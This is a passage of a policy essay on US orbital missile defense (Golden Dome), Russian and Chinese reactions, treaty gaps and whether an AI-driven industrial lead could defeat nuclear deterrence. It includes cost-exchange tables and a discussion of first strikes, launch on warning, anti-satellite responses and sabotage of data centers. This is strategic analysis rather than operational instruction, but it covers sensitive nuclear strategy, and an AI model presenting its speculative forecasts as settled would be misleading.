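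There are other explanations. Press connects the change to China's growing power and its more active foreign policy. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, has said that China built the silo fields to upset US force planning. Aiming two warheads at each of 320 silos would take 640, more than a third of the 1,770 the United States has deployed. Moric, a critic of missile defense, also writes that US defenses are not the only reason for Russian and Chinese expansion and that these defenses give both governments a pretext for it.

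Whatever its cause, China's buildup has weakened the case for US primacy. In 2006 Lieber and Press wrote that Chinese modernization was moving at a "glacial pace". By 2023 they wrote in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* that China was on track to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years.

### What Russia and China say about Golden Dome

Russia warned soon after Trump's January 2025 order that US interceptors in orbit would add to the militarization of space. In a joint statement on May 8, 2025, Russia and China called the program "deeply destabilizing" and accused the United States of ignoring the link between offensive and defensive weapons. After Trump presented the design later that month, China's foreign ministry urged him to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder. He called the program a sovereign matter for the United States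 and said it made talks on strategic stability more necessary.

The two governments were more conciliatory in November 2026, when Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen. In a joint statement, the leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won. Xi did not repeat China's usual position that it will negotiate only after the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's list of the statement's main points does not include missile defense.

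Peters thinks Russian and Chinese complaints are partly for show, since both countries are building their own missile defenses. He also sees little evidence that Golden Dome will make either country deploy weapons faster. There is no clear sign that it has so far, but that is weak evidence about the future because the United States has no interceptors in orbit, both countries were already modernizing, and a decision made in 2025 might not produce new missiles for years.

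### The danger while the shield is unfinished

An incomplete constellation could alarm a rival long before it could protect the United States from a full attack. Engaging all 110 missiles at Hami would take about 27,300 interceptors. With only 2,000 in orbit, less than a tenth of that number, about eight would be within reach at any moment, far too few to stop 110 missiles. But at the accuracy Press describes, only four or five of the silos would survive a U.S. first strike, and eight interceptors might stop most of their missiles. Chinese planners could therefore see even this partial constellation as dangerous.

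Rivals would also have years to respond before the shield was finished. The most obvious response is to build more weapons, which costs money but does not by itself make war more likely. Press thinks a country can keep its arsenal secure without greatly expanding it if it combines hardened silos with mobile missiles and other delivery systems, so that an attacker has to solve several different problems at once.

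A quicker response is to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. In the earlier example, suppose the rival launched 200 of its 600 warheads before the first strike destroyed 90 percent of the others. The shield would face 240 warheads instead of 60. Between 48 and 192 would get through, depending on how many the shield could engage.

Launch on warning is cheap and would largely restore the threat of retaliation, but a false alarm could then start a war. The *Introduction* to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable recounts how, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and alerts spread to other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, indicating that war had begun. An officer realized the mistake before the base launched its nuclear-armed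 interceptors.

The *Introduction* lists other changes a threatened country might make, such as letting field commanders decide to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with their leaders. This would make a decapitation strike less useful but would let more people make that decision. A country might also plan to strike first, before it lost its weapons. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, describes the concern that smaller nuclear states have reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis. Preble and Ruiz point out that Lieber and Press acknowledged a version of this danger in 2006, that a rival afraid of a US first strike might act rashly and bring on the war that primacy was supposed to prevent.

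The rival could also attack the constellation. Stein and colleagues consider more missiles, faster engines and similar measures fairly harmless to stability, but they worry about responses that target satellites. Regular laser dazzling, space mines or nuclear weapons in orbit would leave both countries less sure whether an attack had begun. The rival might be tempted to attack before the shield is finished, when it could disable a large share of the interceptors with few weapons. But it would risk war to stop a system it could probably overcome by adding missiles, so such an early attack seems much less likely in peacetime than during a crisis.

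### The case that defenses make a crisis safer

Peters argues that missile defense contributes to stability rather than undermines it, because it makes an attack on the United States, particularly a limited one, less likely to succeed. He defines stability as a condition in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first.

He also thinks defenses would make US promises to defend allies more believable. During the Cold War, Europeans wondered whether an American president would risk New York to save Paris. A shield that could blunt an attack on New York would ease that doubt and make an enemy less likely to test the promise.

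History gives Peters some support by showing that a country that can disarm its rival will not necessarily try. He writes that for roughly the first 15 years of the Cold War, the United States could have carried out a successful first strike on the Soviet Union but chose not to. It also did not attack China in the early 1960s, when China was close to getting the bomb.

This record should ease fears that a shield would lead directly to an American attack, but it is less reassuring about how a rival would behave. The Soviet Union responded to its weakness in those years by building an arsenal large enough to end it. Peters's definition also has to apply to both sides. A shield reduces a rival's incentive to make a small attack on the United States, but it can increase the American incentive to strike first in a war that already seems unavoidable, and the rival has to plan for that.

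Peters makes a newer argument, that in a world with three large nuclear powers the United States will probably need missile defenses to protect its second strike, because Russia and China might together be able to disarm it even if neither could alone. But more than half of the deployed US warheads are on submarines, and a second attacker would not by itself reveal where those submarines were. Defenses around bases and command posts would help protect the rest of the force, and would threaten Russian and Chinese retaliation much less than a constellation that covers their silo fields.

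He concedes that a country with both a secure second strike and the ability to disarm a rival might look highly threatening to the other two powers, and that keeping all three stable may require political agreements as well as weapons.

### What the treaties now allow

No treaty prevents the United States from putting interceptors in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not weapons that destroy their targets by collision. The ABM Treaty banned such interceptors, but it is no longer in force and nothing has replaced it.

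International law also does little to restrict attacks on the interceptors. The 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in space does not bind China, which never signed it, and any country may build and test ground-launched anti-satellite weapons. The United States' 2022 pledge not to conduct destructive tests was voluntary.

Moscow has sought a ban on weapons in space since at least August 1983, when it proposed a treaty and suspended its anti-satellite tests. Russia and China offered newer drafts in 2008 and 2014. The United States objected that the drafts contained no means of verification and would still allow ground-based anti-satellite weapons, which Russia and China were developing.

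New START did little to limit missile defense even before it expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia recognized in its preamble that offensive and defensive weapons are connected, but the treaty's main restriction on defenses was a ban on converting long-range missile launchers to hold interceptors. It capped deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 for each side under its counting rules. China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its arsenal.

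A new agreement that covered only warheads could make the problem worse. Press explains that equal reductions used to be safe because each side gave up both targets and the weapons needed to destroy the other's targets. Accurate conventional weapons can increasingly destroy nuclear targets too, and warhead limits do not cover them. Interceptors also make cuts riskier, since a shield that can engage 60 warheads matters far more to an adversary with 600 than to one with 6,000. Russia and China would therefore have good reason to demand limits on interceptors before agreeing to large cuts.

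Other disputes have also blocked negotiations. Washington broke off its strategic talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and China declined to continue nuclear talks after a meeting in November 2023, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan. The dialogue announced in Shenzhen could reopen both channels, but the three presidents did not set out any steps to limit their arsenals.

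## Could a large lead in AI and automated industry reverse the balance?

At today's prices, a rival can add missiles far more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect one country to gain a large enough lead in AI and automated manufacturing that it might overcome this disadvantage. If interceptors became as cheap as the most detailed of these forecasts assumes, the United States could afford enough of them to engage every missile now in China's desert silos. But China could switch to missiles that burn out faster and to weapons that interceptors cannot reach, so the outcome would depend heavily on how long China had to respond.

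### The case for a decisive lead

Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He expected this to include "impenetrable missile defense". He also predicted that better sensors would find submarines and mobile missiles, and that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. In his view, a lead of a couple of years would bring "complete dominance", even over a nuclear power.

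Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. Another is an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent. Neither example shows that a technological lead can overcome nuclear deterrence. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a defense that stopped 99 percent of 300 nuclear missiles would still let three through.

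Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect superintelligence to upset the balance of power. They list an anti-missile system among the "superweapons" that could give one state a monopoly on strategic power, and argue that rivals would be tempted to act before that happened.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then afford tens of thousands of orbital interceptors to shoot down any enemy missiles that survived its first strike. This argument requires neither superintelligence nor robots.

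The essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion. Half of that is for launching satellites of about 1,000 kg each at $100 per kilogram, and half is for hardware at $100,000 per satellite. Pimpale thinks such a system, together with ground-based interceptors, could stop a few dozen missiles that survived a first strike but probably not an intact arsenal.

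### The case that deterrence would survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence, although they told 80,000 Hours that very rapid progress could change their view. They accept that AI could predict a missile's path, speed up decisions and help tell warheads from decoys. But training software to recognize decoys requires reliable data on them, and rivals have good reason to hide that data or corrupt it by staging misleading missile tests.

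They also question whether leaders would trust such a system. Lalwani imagined telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to risk American cities on a claim that nobody could test in advance.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure either way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most valuable work better than people. They argue that nuclear arsenals may resist it partly because the weapons are old and simple, with no network connection for an attacker to hack. Physics also limits how far a submarine's sound travels through seawater, and AI cannot change that. But they think AI could threaten the systems that transmit launch orders.

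They add that even if deterrence holds, a country with much better AI could win proxy wars in places where its rival would not risk nuclear war. The weaker country could still protect its own territory but would lose influence elsewhere.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a country time to make its retaliation harder to stop. A country with its own advanced AI could do this fast enough, but one without it would eventually fall too far behind.

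### Where a tenfold saving would come from

Pimpale bases the forecast partly on the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales make up another 21 to 22 percent. Much of this spending pays for office work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making products and providing services, including launches.

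If AI made all research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To cut them tenfold, the companies would also have to make their products and services three to five times cheaper. AI could help with that too, since the work includes a lot of engineering, but the companies would still have to pay for materials and physical labor.

Components could also become cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers development and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. Making 100,000 interceptors would spread those costs over many more units, so part of the saving would come from mass production rather than AI.

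The starting price matters as much as the size of the cut. Pimpale starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, equivalent to $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor today. But those interceptors were meant to weigh less than 100 kg, a tenth of the launch weight Pimpale assumes. The Congressional Budget Office's 2026 average is $22 million per satellite. A tenfold cut would bring that to $2.2 million, so 100,000 satellites would cost $220 billion instead of $20 billion.

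Pimpale acknowledges that production is the greatest technical uncertainty. AI may be able to design a cheap interceptor, but making hundreds of thousands to a consistent standard requires practical knowledge that manufacturers gain through experience. AI has so far progressed faster in software than Pimpale expected. Pimpale forecast that AI would complete multi-day software tasks on its own in the early 2030s, but by December 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

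### How cheap an interceptor would have to be

Pimpale illustrates how AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio by comparing a $100,000 interceptor with a $1 million missile. The defender's tenfold advantage in this example depends on matching one interceptor with one missile. But each missile that China added at Hami would require about 248 more interceptors in orbit, costing about $25 million. The defender would need four sets over 20 years, for a total of about $99 million.

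A real ICBM costs far more than $1 million, which helps the defender. The table shows the highest price per satellite, including launch, at which the defender would break even at Hami over 20 years. It compares that price with Stein and colleagues' low estimate of $4.3 million and the Budget Office's $22 million.

| Cost of one added missile | Break-even price per satellite | Cut needed from $4.3 million | Cut needed from $22 million |
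|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000 | 4,300-fold | 22,000-fold |
| $42 million | $42,000 | 100-fold | 520-fold |
| $100 million | $101,000 | 43-fold | 220-fold |

Moric estimates that a Russian or Chinese missile costs $42 million. Even if a missile cost $100 million, a tenfold cut in the price of interceptors would not let the defender break even. Pimpale's own forecast of $200,000 per satellite, including launch, is about twice the break-even price in that case.

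### Winning the race while losing the exchange

A sufficiently rich defender could afford to spend more than the attacker. The next table gives the 20-year cost-exchange ratio at Hami for a $42 million missile. If both countries spent the same share of their economies on the race, each ratio is also how many times larger the defender's economy would have to be than the attacker's.

| Price of each satellite in orbit | Missile burns for 190 seconds | Missile burns for 100 seconds |
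|---|---|---|
| $22 million | 520 | 2,500 |
| $4.3 million | 102 | 480 |
| $2.2 million | 52 | 250 |
| $430,000 | 10 | 48 |
| $200,000 | 4.7 | 23 |

If satellites cost $430,000 each, a tenth of the low estimate, the United States would already be rich enough to keep up with Russia in a race against missiles like those at Hami, but it would need much faster growth to gain a similar advantage over China.

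Tom Davidson considers whether AI could produce such growth in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When AI and robots can do most work, a country can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world has 40 percent. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only two and a half times, and the larger bloc's share has risen to 86 percent.

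The result requires the leader to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. If China kept its present share of the rest of the world's output, the US economy would then be about ten times the size of China's. That would be just enough to match China's spending if each satellite cost $430,000 and China's missiles still burned for 190 seconds.

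Davidson considers the spread of technology the strongest objection. Countries that are behind can copy inventions instead of developing their own, and US companies would want to sell AI services to foreign factories. To stay far ahead, the United States would have to give up many profitable sales. Most economists also do not expect AI to speed up growth this much. Davidson adds that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But his analysis deliberately leaves out military intervention by other countries.

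The gains from cheaper interceptors and a larger economy also overlap. An economy grows partly because its factories can make more satellites and other goods with the same resources. Counting that improvement both as a lower price and as higher output exaggerates the defender's advantage.

Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but still have little ability to force it to give way on vital matters. By the same method as in the table, countering each fast-burn missile that North Korea added would cost the defender about 580 times what the missile cost North Korea at $4.3 million per satellite, or about 3,000 times at the Budget Office's price of $22 million. The two allies could already afford such a race at the lower price, but not at the higher one.

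A large country could easily afford a constellation at Pimpale's price. Replacing a fifth of the 100,000 satellites each year would cost about $4 billion, or half a percent of annual US defense spending, which is more than $800 billion. By the averaging formula, about 400 interceptors would be within reach of Hami at any moment. If the missiles burned for 190 seconds, the whole constellation could fire two interceptors at each of the 320 missiles that China's desert silos can hold.

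That is much better than Pimpale's own estimate, which assumed that 100,000 interceptors might be needed to stop ten missiles launched from one place. If AI made satellites this cheap, China could no longer rely only on building more missiles of the same kind.

### What AI could improve

AI could shorten the release time by tracking missiles faster and firing interceptors without waiting for a person, but even firing at the instant of launch would reduce the number needed for Hami by only about 28 percent. Better software also would not let a satellite see a missile through thick cloud any sooner.

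Cheap manufacturing and lighter materials could make faster interceptors practical, so the constellation would need fewer of them. But almost all of them would still be out of range at any given moment.

China could recover much of its advantage by shortening its missiles' burn time to 100 seconds. Only about 85 of Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would then be within reach of the 110 silos at Hami, and fewer after allowing for the time they need to accelerate and descend.

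An interceptor that accelerates at 15 times gravity, as Wright assumes, could not reach a 60-second missile. But Sprint, a US ground-based interceptor of the 1970s, accelerated at about 100 times gravity, according to Pimpale. An orbital interceptor that matched this acceleration, reached 6 km per second and left 15 seconds after the missile's launch could hit a 60-second missile up to about 140 km to either side of it.

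The defender would need roughly 4,100 such interceptors for each missile at Hami. Even at $200,000 each, four sets would cost $3.3 billion, nearly 80 times the price of Moric's missile. The interceptor would also be difficult to design, because it would have to carry a sensitive infrared telescope, which Sprint did not. AI might make it possible to intercept missiles that today's designs could not reach, but the attacker could still make interception very expensive by giving up some payload.

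The strongest economic case that AI could help the defender may be for ground-based interceptors, which have no absentee ratio. Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of a US ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million. Each could carry tens of small kill vehicles. Its silo would still cost about $21 million, because AI would do little to reduce construction costs. If one such interceptor could destroy every warhead from a $42 million missile, the defender would spend less than the attacker.

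Reversing the balance would require a reliable way to identify decoys. Pimpale suggests using lasers in orbit, which would need much less energy to identify a decoy than to destroy a warhead. A short pulse would vaporize a thin layer of each object's surface, and the escaping vapor would push a light decoy onto a new path but barely move a heavy warhead. Electrically powered solid-state lasers have improved greatly, and Lockheed Martin built one with a continuous output of 300 kilowatts in 2023. An attacker could respond by making its decoys heavier, but it would have to give up some payload. A laser that could identify decoys would threaten deterrence more than a modest fall in the price of boost-phase interceptors would, but nobody has demonstrated a system that can do this during an attack.

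AI could also reduce the number of missiles the shield has to intercept. Pimpale proposes finding submarines with satellites that use radar to detect their wakes or laser pulses to look up to 200 meters below the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Responding to similar ideas, Winter-Levy argued that the drones have limited endurance and would have to operate in hostile waters, and that a country could fool them with recordings of submarines. He cited a study by Tom Stefanick, which concluded that missile submarines would probably remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years.

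Mobile missiles are easier to find because their trucks show up on satellite images. But Lalwani noted that a country could hide the trucks under netting or build decoys, neither of which requires advanced AI. Pimpale expects a longer contest in which satellites might detect exhaust leaking from covered roads, and the rival might then seal the tunnels or use electric trucks. This would make the missiles harder to find, but they would lose much of the advantage of driving on ordinary roads.

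Boost-phase interceptors could not stop a torpedo, a smuggled bomb or a cruise missile, however much they improved. Pimpale does not consider Russia's Poseidon torpedo a major threat, because sonar near coastal cities could detect it and ordinary torpedoes could destroy it. That may be right, but the leader would then have to build this second defense and have it ready at the same time as the shield in orbit.

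### Building faster than a rival can react

Winter-Levy thought the outcome depended on whether AI turned into a military advantage faster than threatened countries could adapt. Some advances would be hard to see. China might not notice, for example, if the United States suddenly became much better at analyzing the satellite images and radio signals it already collects. Orbital interceptors would give much more warning, because anyone could watch the launches.

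Pimpale estimates that building the defenses would take three to five years. Finishing 100,000 satellites in that time would require 20,000 to 33,000 a year, while SpaceX has put little more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit since 2019. If each of the 100,000 satellites weighed 1,000 kg, launching them all would take about 1,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each, or 200 to 333 flights a year. Starship had flown 15 times by November 2026. Aschenbrenner forecasts millions of interceptors. Launching even one million satellites of 715 kg each would take about 7,200 flights, and replacing a fifth of them each year would take about four flights a day.

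Automated factories might reach such a rate, but a country would first have to build them, and it would also have to test the interceptors. The companies competing to build interceptors for Golden Dome do not have to hit a target with one until 2029.

China could do a lot in three to five years. It has expanded its silos and warheads since 2019 without the kind of AI these forecasts assume. Pimpale put the US lead over China in AI at about seven months. If that gap held, China would have AI as good as the model that designed the US interceptors about seven months after the US did, years before the constellation was complete. It could use that AI to speed up work on fast-burn missiles, better decoys or its own automated factories.

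Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes how a small lead could grow quickly once AI took over AI research, and notes that China might lack the computing power to use its models as widely as the United States, even if they were equally good. Pimpale argues that the leader could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could produce the next. But for this to work against the missiles at Hami, the leader would have to improve its interceptors faster than China could replace its missiles, and launch tens of thousands of new satellites with each improvement. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not move fast enough to overcome China's deterrent.

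Russia is in a weaker position because it has little AI industry of its own. The essay predicts that Russia's economy and weapons will become obsolete unless another country, such as China, supplies it with computing power and advanced models. Delays to Russia's Sarmat and Poseidon weapons partly support this prediction. Russia could need a decade or more to develop a new fast-burn missile, which would be too late if the United States could build a constellation in three to five years.

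Russia could respond with weapons it already has, without a new ICBM. It could load more warheads onto existing missiles, put more nuclear cruise missiles on submarines or prepare to launch on warning. The United States would have to counter all of these steps before it could ignore Russian threats. Lacking AI seems more dangerous to Russia over decades than in the time it takes to build one constellation. According to the essay, smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries.

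A rival could also try to slow the leader's AI program. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence in which any country that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect sabotage. The attacks could start with hacking and, in the extreme, include missile strikes on data centers. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect US superintelligence to leave it powerless. If so, Delaney puts the chance that China would delay US development by at least six months through sabotage at about 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 percent. Together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

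Delaney also lists the difficulty of overcoming nuclear weapons as a reason to doubt the first step. Even an early superintelligence might leave a rival able to launch dozens of warheads. If Chinese leaders were confident of that, they would have less reason to risk war by attacking American data centers. They could instead watch for interceptor launches and respond to those.

As a last resort, a country could threaten to retaliate without launching a missile. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it could set off a hidden stockpile of nuclear weapons on its own territory to cause a nuclear winter, a severe cooling of the global climate. Missile defense could not stop those explosions. Goldstein and Salib also describe "dead hand" systems, which would launch an arsenal automatically unless someone regularly stopped them, but launching automatically would not help the missiles get past a shield.

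Such an explosion probably would not do enough damage abroad. In models of nuclear winter, the cooling comes mainly from the smoke of burning cities, so explosions in a remote place would probably cool the climate much less. Pimpale finds that even if the bombs were designed to spread more radioactive fallout, most of it would land near the explosion, far from an enemy across the Pacific. A government making this threat would also have to convince its rival that it would devastate its own country first. That might be believable if the government faced conquest, but not if it faced a demand to give up a disputed island.
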